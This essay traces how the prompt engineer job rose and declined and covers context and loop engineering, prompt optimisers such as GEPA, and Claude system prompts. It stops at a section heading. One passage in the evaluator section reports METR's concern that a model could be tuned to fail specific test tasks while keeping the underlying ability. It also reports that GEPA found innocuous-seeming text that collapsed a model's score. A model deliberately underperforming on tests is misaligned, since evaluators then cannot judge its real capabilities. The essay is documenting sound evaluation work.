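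Anthropic's *Cross-functional Prompt Engineer* job offered a better chance to someone who wrote well but had never worked as a programmer. Anthropic was open to "exceptional prompters" who were less comfortable with coding, provided they knew basic Python and could navigate unfamiliar code. A background in philosophy, ethics or psychology was an advantage. The work included writing prompts to generate training data, and the company wanted someone who could judge "what issues are promptable versus requiring model-layer changes".

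In 2023 Anthropic wanted someone to help its customers write prompts and to build them a library of good examples. The prompt engineers of 2026 would work mainly on Anthropic's own products, where a badly written line could affect every user at once. This helps explain why the later job posts emphasized testing, review and responding to incidents so heavily. The 2023 advertisement had already asked for testing, but the new prompt engineers would also be responsible for what went wrong after release.

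The top salary of $405,000 was 21% above the figure that made headlines in early 2023, but no higher than Anthropic had offered a research prompt engineer in May 2024. The Claude Code advertisement lists the salary under the grade "SWE-G 5-6". SWE commonly stands for software engineer, so Anthropic apparently paid these prompt engineers on its ordinary engineering scale.

Even Anthropic was advertising few prompt engineering jobs in spring 2026. Its list of vacancies, *Join our team*, had hundreds of entries, of which two were for prompt engineers and one was for a manager of the Agent Prompts & Evals team. Several others were for "Applied AI Engineers".

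Some of the same work went to people with other titles. In 2025 Anthropic looked for an "Experience Prompt Designer" with expertise in content design to write and test prompts. Anthropic also advertised for a *Product Designer, Evals & Prompts*, who would revise prompts, build automatic graders to check them, and rerun the graders on each new model. Problems that no prompt could fix would go to the people who train the models. This advertisement also mentions a separate "prompt engineering team", so Anthropic still had one in September 2026.

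At least one government body also recruited for the role, for work closer to safety testing. In July 2024 AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, advertised for a Senior Prompt Engineer at £65,000 to £135,000. Vu and Oppenlaender describe the job as eliciting capabilities from advanced models and improving the scaffolds around them.

### AI engineers, context and loops

"AI engineer", the first of the titles said to have replaced "prompt engineer", is the older of the two. Vu and Oppenlaender cite a study by Meesters and colleagues of 367 Dutch advertisements for AI engineers from 2018 to 2021, before most employers had heard of prompts. Employers were using the title for three jobs: one centred on building models, one on writing software, and one that combined them. The title later came to include people who build products on top of language models, and some prompt engineering became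 part of the job.

AI engineer is the more successful title. Thompson (2026), in *The Job Title That Didn't Exist Two Years Ago*, reports that it came first on LinkedIn's 2026 list of the fastest-growing jobs. Thompson writes that some companies had absorbed the prompt engineer into this broader role, but does not say how many. The pay was more ordinary, with Crouse citing a median of $106,386 using data from the job sites Indeed and ZipRecruiter.

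The term "context engineering" came next, naming a practice more than a job. Tobi Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, used it in a post on 19 June 2025, and Karpathy took it up six days later. According to Januschewsky's summary, Karpathy argued that people hear "prompt" and think of a short request in a chat window, when serious applications need far more.

Some of this work goes beyond writing instructions. *Context Engineering Is the New Prompt Engineering* (2026), an article for software engineers, describes business agents that have carefully written prompts but still answer from out-of-date records or show people information they have no right to see. Better wording won't fix either fault. The agents need software that checks permissions, keeps records current and tracks where each piece of information came from, and building it is closer to data engineering than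 to writing.

Much of context engineering is work that prompt engineers were already doing. Two months before Lütke's post, employers were asking, in a few of the 72 advertisements in the Oulu study, for experience with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Januschewsky points out that Anthropic still tells developers, in its guidance on context engineering, to write clear system prompts and choose a few varied examples, which he considers prompt craft under a new name. In February 2026, Anthropic advertised for "prompt and context engineers" to fill a job called Prompt Engineer.

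"Loop engineering" followed in June 2026. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in an interview, "My job is to write loops." A loop is a program that gives an agent a task, checks the result, and sends the agent back to improve it. On 7 June Peter Steinberger, founder of the OpenClaw agent project, posted what he called a "monthly reminder" to stop prompting coding agents. The same day Addy Osmani, an engineer and writer on software, published the essay "Loop Engineering". By August, according to Stetskov, there were courses on the subject.

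In March 2024, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that all programmers could become prompt engineers. By June 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 was quoting him second-hand as saying "Nobody writes prompts anymore" (*老黄：Prompt已死，整个AI圈都在疯狂追Loop*, 2026).

The idea behind loops dates back to at least 2020, when Robertson carried results by hand from one GPT-3 conversation to the next to add up a list of numbers. AutoGPT, a program from spring 2023, was meant to make GPT-4 work on its own, but it became notorious for getting stuck. By 2026, better models had made loops practical for daily work. Designing them takes skills that a writer of single prompts didn't need, such as deciding how a program should check a result and when it should stop. Someone still has to write the prompts that the program sends.

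Writers often list these terms as successive eras. For *從 Prompt Engineering 到 Graph Engineering*, the Taiwanese developer useKevin (2026) checked 50 sources to trace when each term first appeared, and found no original source that proposed the whole sequence. Content sites had assembled it afterwards from separate events. There were three conflicting accounts of who invented "harness engineering", which dates from February 2026, and three conflicting definitions of "loop engineering". "Graph engineering" was three days old when useKevin wrote about it and was based on a single post. Stetskov describes that post as at least half a joke, but roadmaps and courses followed.

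There is little hiring evidence from the second half of 2026, and most of it concerns AI skills generally. Jules White, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt, whose prompt engineering course is popular, told Fields (2026) in July that people with the title "purely 'prompt engineer'" were rare in his experience. Fields also cites an April report from the US National Association of Colleges and Employers, in which nearly a third of employers wanted early-career staff who could use AI, and 60% gave interns tasks that involved it. Januschewsky, who had predicted that prompting would create new roles of its own, wrote in October that he could not find them in the data, at least under the title of prompt engineer.

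## Four readings of the episode

Observers have drawn at least four lessons from the rise and decline of the prompt engineer: that better models removed the need for the skill, that the work moved elsewhere, that there was never much skill involved, and that the episode should worry anyone who tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Each lesson combines arguments that different people made for different purposes, and few of them would accept all the arguments grouped with their own.

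### A workaround that better models removed

In 2022, before most people had heard of prompt engineering, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said, "I don't think we'll be doing prompt engineering in five years" (quoted in Fore). He thought people would type or speak normally and the computer would do what they wanted. In *AI for the Next Era*, an interview with the investor Reid Hoffman, he described a user who says what they want and then refines it over several turns. He said DALL-E and the programming assistant Copilot already did some of this "in very early ways".

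On this view, an odd prompt makes up for something the model does badly. If the prompt works well enough for people to notice, developers have a reason to make it unnecessary. Two of the best-known tricks lost most of their purpose once developers trained models to follow plain requests and write out their steps.

Some tests fit this account. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) reports that adding worked examples to prompts for short programming tasks produced double-digit average gains for GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model, but small gains or losses for the newer GPT-4o. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) tested a prompt that told models to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and forbade them to use outside knowledge. Based on results from three OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, the paper concluded that the benefit of such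 a prompt depends on how capable the model already is.

Oguz Acar, a marketing professor at King's College London, looked at the episode from the user's side. He published "AI Prompt Engineering Isn't the Future" in the Harvard Business Review in June 2023, and argued for what he calls problem formulation in a later article for marketers, *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. When a company's sales fall, a manager might ask a model for promotion ideas. Acar would first find out whether the cause was a new competitor, a change in taste or a fault in the product. He would then break the problem into parts, consider whether it was the right problem, and decide what limits a solution had to respect.

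Acar expected all of this to stay useful because none of it depends on how a particular model reacts to a particular phrase. He was content to leave the phrasing to machines. ChatGPT could already turn a very basic request into a detailed prompt for DALL-E, and researchers had built a system called GATE that draws out what users want instead of relying on them to phrase it well.

By July 2025 the data scientist Chris von Csefalvay, in *The Snowmobile Symptom*, felt that events had mostly proved him right in calling prompt engineering a "stopgap solution". Models had become smarter and needed much less of it. Altman had spoken warmly of the job that April, as an example of new work nobody could have imagined decades earlier. That is consistent with his five-year prediction, which runs until 2027, since a job can be real and still be temporary.

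### Work that moved into software and other jobs

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had hoped that the term "prompt engineering" would convey how hard it is to build reliable prompts, but he found that most people took it to be "a laughably pretentious term for typing things into a chatbot". He therefore welcomed "context engineering" when Tobi Lütke and Andrej Karpathy promoted it in June 2025. If Willison is right about how people understood the older term, many of those who declared prompt engineering dead were thinking only of typing things into a chatbot.

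Lütke defined the core skill as "providing all the context for the task to be plausibly solvable". Suppose a shop's AI assistant has to decide whether a customer may return a coat. Without the order date and the refund policy, even a much more intelligent model couldn't answer reliably, because those facts are in the shop's records, not in the model's training data.

Supplying everything doesn't solve the problem either. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Shopify CEO and ex-OpenAI researcher agree that context engineering beats prompt engineering*, Karpathy warns that a model can't do its best with too little context, while too much can raise costs and lower performance. Someone therefore has to choose what to include, or write software that does, and Karpathy counts compacting the material as part of the job.

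*Context Engineering* (2026), a paper about systems of many agents inside companies, treats prompt engineering as one part of this larger job. Prompt engineering deals with a single question, answer and context. It still works for that, and the paper calls it "a mistake" to declare it dead. But the paper argues that it remains a craft, while a company running many agents needs systems, documentation and deliberate trade-offs.

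Some of the work also went to people who don't work on software. Malcolm Frank, who runs TalentGenius, told Fast Company that prompting had become part of almost every role. "It's turned from a job into a task very, very quickly," he said, as TechSpot reports. Tim Tully, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, similarly saw AI changing how people work more than creating new jobs.

Acar mentions typists among the occupations that technology has removed, but the example fits Frank's argument too. Firms stopped employing typists partly because other employees learned to type, so the loss of those jobs didn't mean that people had stopped typing.

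### Less than its promoters claimed

Both of those accounts assume there was a substantial skill to remove or relocate. Allison Shrivastava, the Indeed economist, gives a reason to doubt there was ever much of an occupation. TechSpot also quotes her as saying in 2025, "I'm not seeing it as a standalone job title." The same article puts the whole North American market for prompt engineering in 2023 at $75.5 million, which would have been enough to pay about 225 people salaries of $335,000.

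The doubts about the skill itself come from researchers who measured what prompts do.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the usual ways of scoring answers had exaggerated prompt sensitivity. A scoring program may look for an answer in a fixed form, or compare the probabilities that a model assigns to each option. If a new prompt leads the model to express a correct answer differently, the program can count it as wrong, and the researcher concludes that the model is sensitive to wording. On one set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt. Most of that variation disappeared when another language model judged the answers by their meaning.

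Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, looked for prompting tricks that work in general. They put 198 difficult science questions to GPT-4o, 100 times each, opening with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer". One opening beat the other by 61 percentage points on one question and trailed it by 63 on another, but over the whole set the two were about equal. Instructions on how to format the answer did make a consistent difference. The researchers concluded that it is hard to tell in advance which prompt will help with which question.

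Much of the folklore may have begun when a user tried a phrase on one question, saw a real and repeatable improvement, and passed the phrase on as a general rule, which others then put in a course. *Context Engineering* defends prompting as a craft but is scathing about this side of it: "Mythology sells courses". It describes "the art of prompting" as a polite way of admitting that nobody yet understands why the results are sometimes impressive.

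*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) distinguishes prompt engineering from "prompt science", which helps separate what deserved the criticism from what didn't. It defines prompt engineering as tuning a prompt for one model, task and dataset, often by brute force and without trying to understand the result. On that definition, a prompt engineer could be good at the job and have nothing general to teach. Prompt science uses prompts to discover regularities in how models behave, and it has to make claims that others can refute. One such claim is that "Let's think step by step" improves accuracy on maths tests.

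### A warning to people who test models

As early as July 2020, in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, the user who had GPT-3 write stories from four different openings argued that when it fails at a task, "that only proves that your prompt didn't work". Gwern likewise argued that critics of language models should vary their approach, check their settings and look at where the answers go wrong before they announce a limit. GPT-3's arithmetic, for instance, improved greatly when people put commas in large numbers, because this changed how its software split the digits into tokens.

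Gwern did accept that some failures are informative. In a test of parity, GPT-3 had to choose between 0 and 1, and the probabilities it assigned to them stayed close to 50:50 however many examples Gwern added. The model seemed to be learning nothing from the examples, rather than misinterpreting a request it could have answered correctly.

The argument became about security when testers began to ask what a model could do in the wrong hands. METR's 2024 guidelines give two reasons, besides the risk of theft, to test a model with improvements as well as in its original form. If a company releases the model widely, many users will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what they might find. The developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. METR wants evaluators to declare that they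 don't expect another team to improve much on their score, and ideally to have another team try.

AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. So an evaluator can't assume that last year's best method will produce the best performance from this year's model.

By 2026 much of the concern had shifted from how prompts were worded to how much computation models were given. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at that year's ICML machine learning conference, the AI researcher Noam Brown argued that a single benchmark score hides trends that matter for safety. Performance keeps rising as models reason for longer, use scaffolds or work in groups. He wants testers to plot performance against computation used, and companies to revise their safety frameworks to account for people who spend heavily on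 computation.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) makes a similar argument about agents. If an agent's score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on what the agent can do, and the longest tasks are the first to run out of budget. Newer models also gain more from extra computation than older ones did, so tests can underestimate models by more as they improve. According to METR (2026), a score at one reasonable budget is enough if scores level off early as the budget grows, but not if they keep rising.

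### Where they agree and where they part

These readings are largely compatible. Frank thought that prompting had spread into ordinary jobs and that AI could now write the prompts, so his view fits two of them. Altman told Hoffman that new companies would adapt large models for medicine and other uses, which is much like the work that context engineers describe. In the programming tests, GPT-4o still gained a little from prompts that added new information through contrasting explanations, roughly as one would expect if models had the old tricks built in but still needed information they lacked.

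The work of Hua and colleagues is useful to both sceptics and worried evaluators. It suggests that prompt writers had less influence than they appeared to. But a model that answered correctly and was marked wrong was also more capable than its score indicated, and the error had nothing to do with prompting skill.

The results from Meincke and colleagues also mean different things to different people. An office manager who wants a reliable assistant cares about the average over many questions, and can ignore whether staff say "please" in their prompts. A safety tester cares about the best result that anyone might get on one dangerous task, so a phrase that adds 60 points on that task is alarming even if it does nothing on average.

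The real disagreements are over four questions: whether the skill vanished or moved, whether wording still matters, how large the remaining elicitation gap is, and whether evaluators can put an upper bound on it. Hardly anyone quoted here has addressed all four, so several table entries, especially in the last two rows, extend an argument to a question its supporters didn't discuss.

| Question | Workaround | Work that moved | Less than claimed | Warning to evaluators |
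|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the skill vanish or move? | Mostly vanished, as models learned to do without it | Moved into software teams and ordinary jobs | There was little special skill to lose | Still needed to test what models can do |
| Does wording still matter? | Less with each new model | Somewhat, but documents and tools matter more | Little on average, and unpredictably on single questions | Sometimes, and in places nobody has checked |
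| How large is the remaining gap? | Small and shrinking | Large for a bare model, smaller for a well-built system | Small, once scoring is sound | Large on long, hard tasks, and perhaps growing |
| Can evaluators bound it? | Increasingly, with plain requests | Only for a particular system | Yes, with good scoring and many repeated runs | Only for stated means and budgets, with a safety margin |

The sharpest conflict is in the row on the size of the gap, where one side expects the gap to shrink as models improve and AISI has found that it can widen. Even here, the two sides may be talking about different things. Altman and Acar had in mind a person making a request, while AISI varied how many tokens an agent could use. Suppose a new model does equally well with a careless prompt and a polished one, but solves twice as many tasks with ten times the token budget. The gap due to wording would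 have closed, as Altman predicted, but an evaluator who tested the model only on the smaller budget would still have missed half the tasks it could solve.

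## Did the skill disappear or move into training and software?

In 2020, someone who wanted a summary from GPT-3 had to write the opening of a document that a summary would follow. By 2026, they could just ask for one. Developers had changed how they trained models, software had taken over some of the search for good wording, and companies had written long instructions to the model that applied to everyone who used their products.

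### Training on plain requests

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a further-trained version of GPT-3, did much to end the need for disguised requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the method. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a wide range of requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model until its answers scored well with the second.

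In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3. A few-shot prompt helped GPT-3, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. Training had therefore improved the answers more than a reasonable prompt could, at least for the kinds of request OpenAI's customers were sending. These figures measure the contractors' preferences, so they don't show that InstructGPT could do anything new.

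*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes a change in users' approach from "show the model some pattern" to "tell the assistant what you want". People who knew nothing about prompt design could now use the models. Somebody still had to know what a good answer looked like, but the contractors put that knowledge into the training data once, so users no longer had to put it into every prompt.

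Asking a model to reason still helped at first after instruction tuning. The GPT-3 version that improved so much when Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" had already been instruction-tuned. That instruction became less dependable with the chat models that followed. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) reports no overall gain from chain-of-thought prompts on abstract puzzles. GPT-3.5 improved on two of the tests, but GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller open model all did worse on a multiple-choice test.

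*Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings with people's. When the sentence was added to the prompt, GPT-4 sometimes gave no reasoning, and sometimes gave its reasoning after the rating, too late to affect it. A firmer instruction made it reason first, but its ratings then matched people's less well than with no instruction at all. Both studies used tasks unlike the arithmetic problems that had made the sentence well known, so they are better evidence that it didn't help with every kind of task than that it had become less useful.

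### Training on problems with known answers

Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps by default. The developer gives the model a problem with a known answer and has it write many attempts, and a program checks each result. Training then makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed ones less likely. Nobody has to write an example solution. If attempts with more steps succeed more often, the model learns to write more steps.

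In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that training raised one model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%, while its answers grew much longer. DeepSeek's training prompt told the model to reason before answering, so the old instruction had moved from the user's prompt into the developer's training set-up. DeepSeek also found that few-shot prompts made the finished R1 model worse, and advised users to describe the problem and the format they wanted.

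In their second *Prompting Science Report* (June 2025), Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton business school tested the step-by-step instruction on newer models, again using difficult science questions. In models without reasoning training, it raised average accuracy a little but made answers less consistent and led to errors on some questions the models would otherwise have got right. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took 20% to 80% longer. In later reports, the team found no dependable benefit from offering a model a tip, threatening it or telling it it was an expert.

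*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, an October 2025 preprint by the independent researcher Imran Khan, is often easier to quote as evidence of the same decline. Khan gave three OpenAI models school-level word problems from GSM8K in three ways: as a bare question, with a request to think step by step, and inside the paper's template, whose strict rules forbade outside knowledge and common sense.

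| Model | Problems | Bare question | Step-by-step request | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

According to Khan, the rules protected GPT-4o from bad assumptions but made GPT-5 too literal. In one of his examples, a girl sells 15 cups of lemonade at $2 each, then 20 more "at the same price". Under the rules, GPT-5 refused to give a total because "the same price" might mean $2 a cup or $30 for the day.

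The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Khan ran each problem once, and the rules beat the step-by-step request on GPT-4o by only four problems. If the two prompts were equally good, a lead that large would occur by chance at least one time in eight. Some of the worked examples are unreliable too. Khan marks GPT-4o wrong for continuing 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 with 17, which fits the pattern. His scoring program first searched for the words "Final Answer:", which only the strict template asked for. If a response lacked those words, the program could take the last number in it as the answer, so some of the differences may come from scoring, as Hua and colleagues suspected of other studies.

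The GPT-5 row is more reliable, and it doesn't support the paper's title. GPT-5 solved 31 more problems when Khan asked it to think step by step, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. That request also told the model to state its final answer clearly, so perhaps the format helped more than the reasoning did. Either way, one extra line in the prompt removed about two-fifths of the errors on problems that were supposed to be easy for GPT-5.

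### Software that searches for wording

A careful prompt writer tries a prompt, looks at the results and revises it. In 2022 Zhou and colleagues automated this routine with a program called Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE. It gave a language model some inputs with the right outputs, asked what instruction might connect them, and scored the suggestions on sample tasks. APE could then ask for variations on the best ones. On the arithmetic test where Kojima's sentence had scored 78.7%, APE found a longer version that scored 82.0%, which began "Let's work this out in a step by step way".

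OPRO, a 2023 method from Google DeepMind, also gave the model a list of earlier prompts and their scores each time it had to write a new one, so that new prompts could build on what had worked. One of the resulting prompts instructed Google's PaLM 2 to "Take a deep breath" and work on the problem step by step. PaLM 2 scored 80.2% on GSM8K with this prompt, against 71.8% with Kojima's sentence. A person might have thought of the phrase, but would have had no reason to expect it to raise the score by eight points.

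DSPy, which Stanford researchers released the same year, made this kind of search part of ordinary programming. A programmer states what each step of a program should receive and produce, and supplies a way to score the result. DSPy runs the program on sample tasks and keeps successful runs as examples for the prompts, so the programmer doesn't have to write a finished prompt.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024), Battle and Gollapudi, researchers at the software company VMware, compared this approach with the advice then circulating online. They built 60 variants of a system prompt from encouraging phrases such as "This will be fun!" and tested them on three open models with GSM8K problems. No variant was best for every model. Prompts that the models wrote for themselves, through an optimiser, nearly always beat the best handmade prompt. One of the winning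 prompts asked the largest model to plot a course through turbulence, as if it were on a starship. The experiment covers only arithmetic and models that are now old, but it casts doubt on claims to know by instinct which words would work.

### How GEPA improves a prompt

Early optimisers mostly learned from scores, which show that a prompt failed but not why. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents an optimiser of the same name that also uses the text from a failed attempt, such as the model's reasoning or a compiler's error message. It can handle systems with several prompts, for example one for writing search queries and another for answering from the results.

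1. Divide the sample tasks into one set for learning and another for comparing prompts. Start a pool that contains only the original prompts, and score them on the comparison set.
2. Choose a candidate from the pool and one of its prompts to change.
3. Run the candidate on a few learning tasks, and record what it did, its scores and any written feedback.
4. Give all this to a language model, which works out in words what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
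5. Run the new version on the same few tasks. Discard it if the score has not improved. Otherwise add it to the pool and score it on the whole comparison set.
6. Return to step 2 until the allowance of runs is used up, then keep the candidate with the best average on the comparison set.

The choice in step 2 matters a good deal. If S(k, i) is the score of candidate k on comparison task i, GEPA finds the highest score anyone has reached on each task and counts the tasks on which each candidate reaches it:

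f(k) = number of tasks i for which S(k, i) = max over all candidates j of S(j, i).

GEPA discards any prompt that another prompt matches or beats on every task. It picks randomly among the rest, with each prompt's chance proportional to the number of tasks on which it has the best score. This is the "Pareto" part of its name. Suppose one prompt solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, a second solves only task 4, and a third solves only task 1. GEPA drops the third because the first also solves task 1. It keeps the second, despite its poor average, because it contains something the first lacks, and picks it a quarter of the time. On four sets of tasks, this rule gained 12.4 points over the original prompts, compared with 6.1 for always improving the current best prompt.

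One system had to answer questions that need facts from several documents. Its original prompt for the second search was a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version runs to most of a page and resembles what a sensible person might write after an afternoon of reading failed searches. It instructs the model to use the second search to look for what is missing instead of rephrasing the question, because the first search has usually covered only one part of it. For instance, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

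The next table shows average scores over six sets of tasks and lists AIME 2025 separately. MIPROv2 is an earlier optimiser that searches for instructions and examples together. GRPO is the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for R1.

| Method | Qwen3 8B, average | Qwen3 8B, AIME | GPT-4.1 Mini, average | GPT-4.1 Mini, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2 | 27.3 | 53.0 | 49.3 |
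| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 20.0 | 58.7 | 51.3 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 32.0 | 65.2 | 59.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.9 | 38.0 | – | – |

GEPA gained about twice as much as MIPROv2 on GPT-4.1 Mini. On Qwen3 8B, a small open model, it also beat reinforcement learning on five of the six test sets, using between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per set compared with 24,000 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did six points better on AIME, but that test has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. The original prompts were very plain, so these gains show what GEPA adds to a first draft. A skilled person would have achieved some of the same improvement, but Agrawal and colleagues didn't include one in the comparison.

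Optimised prompts also transferred between models better than prompt writers' experience would suggest. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, more than the rival optimisers achieved when they worked on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. That fits the content of the prompts, which mostly explain the task. An explanation should help any model that can follow it, whereas a prompt about a starship captain may help only one.

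The researchers also used the search to look for harmless-seeming additions that would lower a score. GPT-5 Mini scored 76% on the AIME problems with a clean prompt, and 10% after GEPA added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. In most of the failures, the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. It may well have solved many of those problems, but a tester who read only the scores would have concluded that it was very bad at mathematics.

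All of these programs need sample tasks and a way to score the results. GEPA also benefits from written feedback, which somebody has to design or supply. Providing these is easy for a maths problem but harder for a letter to a bereaved customer, mostly because a person must first decide what counts as a good letter.

### Instructions that users do not see

Much of the remaining prompt writing happens inside the companies that sell AI products. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude chat apps in August 2024, as Willison noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024). The 9 November 2026 version for Claude Opus 5, printed in English in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), is more than 4,000 words long, so a ten-word question typed into the app is a tiny fraction of the text the model receives.

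Suppose a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a toddler. In the November prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to ask for the child's age and weight if the parent has given neither, to search the web for the product's label, and to check it against an official copy. If Claude cannot find the label, it should not give a dose from memory. In 2023, an expert user might have written some of these instructions into the question, but now Claude receives them whenever a parent asks, without the parent knowing they exist.

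Other lines deal with style. Anthropic asks Claude for short, direct sentences and no more than one question in each response, and bans the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) called the ban a "hot fix", a quick repair for a habit that remained after training. He wondered whether the ban would last, and it was still in the Opus 5 prompt two months later.

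Even the published text is only part of what the model receives. According to *System prompts*, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, adds that the prompts for Claude Code and for Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work, are not public. When he asked the Fable 5.1 model about a rule missing from the published text, it replied that further blocks cover memory, search and other features. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Anthropic's statement about other versions also suggests that the published text is incomplete.

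Anthropic's updates to these prompts don't apply to its API, which programs use to access Claude directly. So a researcher who tests Claude through the API is testing it without instructions it has when most of the public uses it.

### Shorter instructions for better models

If better models need less instruction, system prompts should get shorter, and some have. Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for its Fable 5 generation of models. Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, explained the change in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*. He said early models needed short prompts with many examples, and prompts then grew as models became better at following them. Prompts were now getting shorter again, he said, because examples tended to hold back a model "more imaginative than the examples we give it".

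Breunig found a smaller case by comparing leaked prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic had told Fable 5 to use one search for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. For Fable 5.1, it replaced these numbers with "Use as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more." Breunig suspects that Fable 5 followed the numbers too literally. He also describes a user whose saved instructions for making slides gave terrible results with Fable 5 until he deleted a good part of them. This is only one user's experience, but it resembles what Khan thought had happened with GPT-5. Anthropic was also advising customers to simplify or remove such instructions.

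Yet the chat prompts are still very long. The published one for Fable 5.1, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), is about as long as the one for Opus 5 and has new passages on song lyrics and cartoon characters. Willison doubts the timing is a coincidence, since these passages appeared within days of news that music publishers were suing Anthropic. A leaked rule about storing users' financial details also grew longer, to make clear that Claude may remember someone's rent but not their salary.

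One reasonable explanation is that a capable model can work out how many searches a question deserves, but not which risks worry Anthropic's lawyers. Better models would then need fewer instructions about how to do a task, but would still need to be told what the company wants. The pattern isn't perfect, because Anthropic also deleted some rules about what it wants, including one that told Claude never to ask people to keep talking to it, and it used the banned words to correct a bad habit in a very capable model.

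Advice to users has not settled either. In September 2025 Anthropic still strongly recommended putting examples in prompts. After Fable 5 appeared the following June, Shihipar warned about them. But in its November prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic has Claude tell users that examples and requests for step-by-step reasoning can help. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* (2026), adapted from the guide Anthropic issued with that model, covers both "What to delete, what to add" and passages from Anthropic worth copying word for word. Someone who learned prompting in 2023 and stopped there would now have some harmful habits.

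### Choosing what the model sees

Prompts written for a single question leave out most of what an agent reads as it works. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from September 2025, explains how to manage the rest. The term "context engineering" suddenly became popular in summer 2025, but Riley Goodside had used it in early 2023, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents*.

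Developers have a technical reason to be selective: models get worse at recalling what is in a text as it grows, a decline that engineers call "context rot". Each token can draw on every other, so doubling a text's length about quadruples the number of token pairs. Models have also seen fewer long texts than short ones in training. Anthropic therefore advises developers to look for the smallest set of useful tokens that will produce the behaviour they want.

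An agent that works for hours will produce more text than the model can take in at once. Anthropic describes several ways to cope:

- **Fetching on demand.** The agent keeps file names, saved searches or links, and opens the documents only when it needs them.
- **Compaction.** When the history gets too long, the model summarises it and starts again from the summary. Claude Code also carries over the five files it used most recently.
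- **Notes.** The agent writes down its progress and reads the notes later. Claude, playing a Pokémon game, kept count of its training over more than a thousand steps.
- **Sub-agents.** A lead agent hands out parts of the task. Each helper may use tens of thousands of tokens and then return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000.

In all of these cases, the model now chooses what to read, what to remember and what to tell its helpers, choices that early users had to make themselves. Engineers still write the instructions for making a summary, and Anthropic tells them to tune those instructions on long, complicated runs, because a detail that seems useless may matter hours later. It also gives familiar advice on system prompts, which is to start with a minimal prompt and the best model available, see where it fails, and add instructions or examples to fix the failures.

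Models also write prompts for other models. To track changes in Claude's system prompts, Willison had Fable 5.1 build a system that automatically sends each change to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, for a summary. Fable wrote Luna's prompt, including which routine changes to skip, but Willison chose the model himself. He picked Luna partly because it was cheap, but mainly because he didn't trust Claude to summarise its own instructions when those might affect its opinions.

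### Who does the work now

Nobody has measured how much of the skill disappeared and how much moved into training or software. Training did away with the tricks that first made prompt writers famous, especially the disguised request and, for most questions, the reminder to reason. Some of the lost tricks, such as threats and promises of tips, may never have helped much.

Trying out prompt variations was the slow part of the job, and software can now do most of it if someone has sample tasks and a reliable way to score the answers. People still have to choose tasks that resemble real use and notice when a bad answer gets a good score.

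Decisions about how a product should behave are now concentrated in a few companies. Anthropic was advertising for only two prompt engineers in spring 2026, but the instructions such a team writes can be added to the start of every conversation in an app. Users can still add their own preferences, but they start from instructions they didn't write and can't fully read.

Ordinary users still have to work out what the problem is and supply the facts the model lacks, roughly as Acar expected. Doing this well takes skill, much as briefing a new colleague does, but few employers have ever hired someone just for that.

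## Does wording still change what a model can do?

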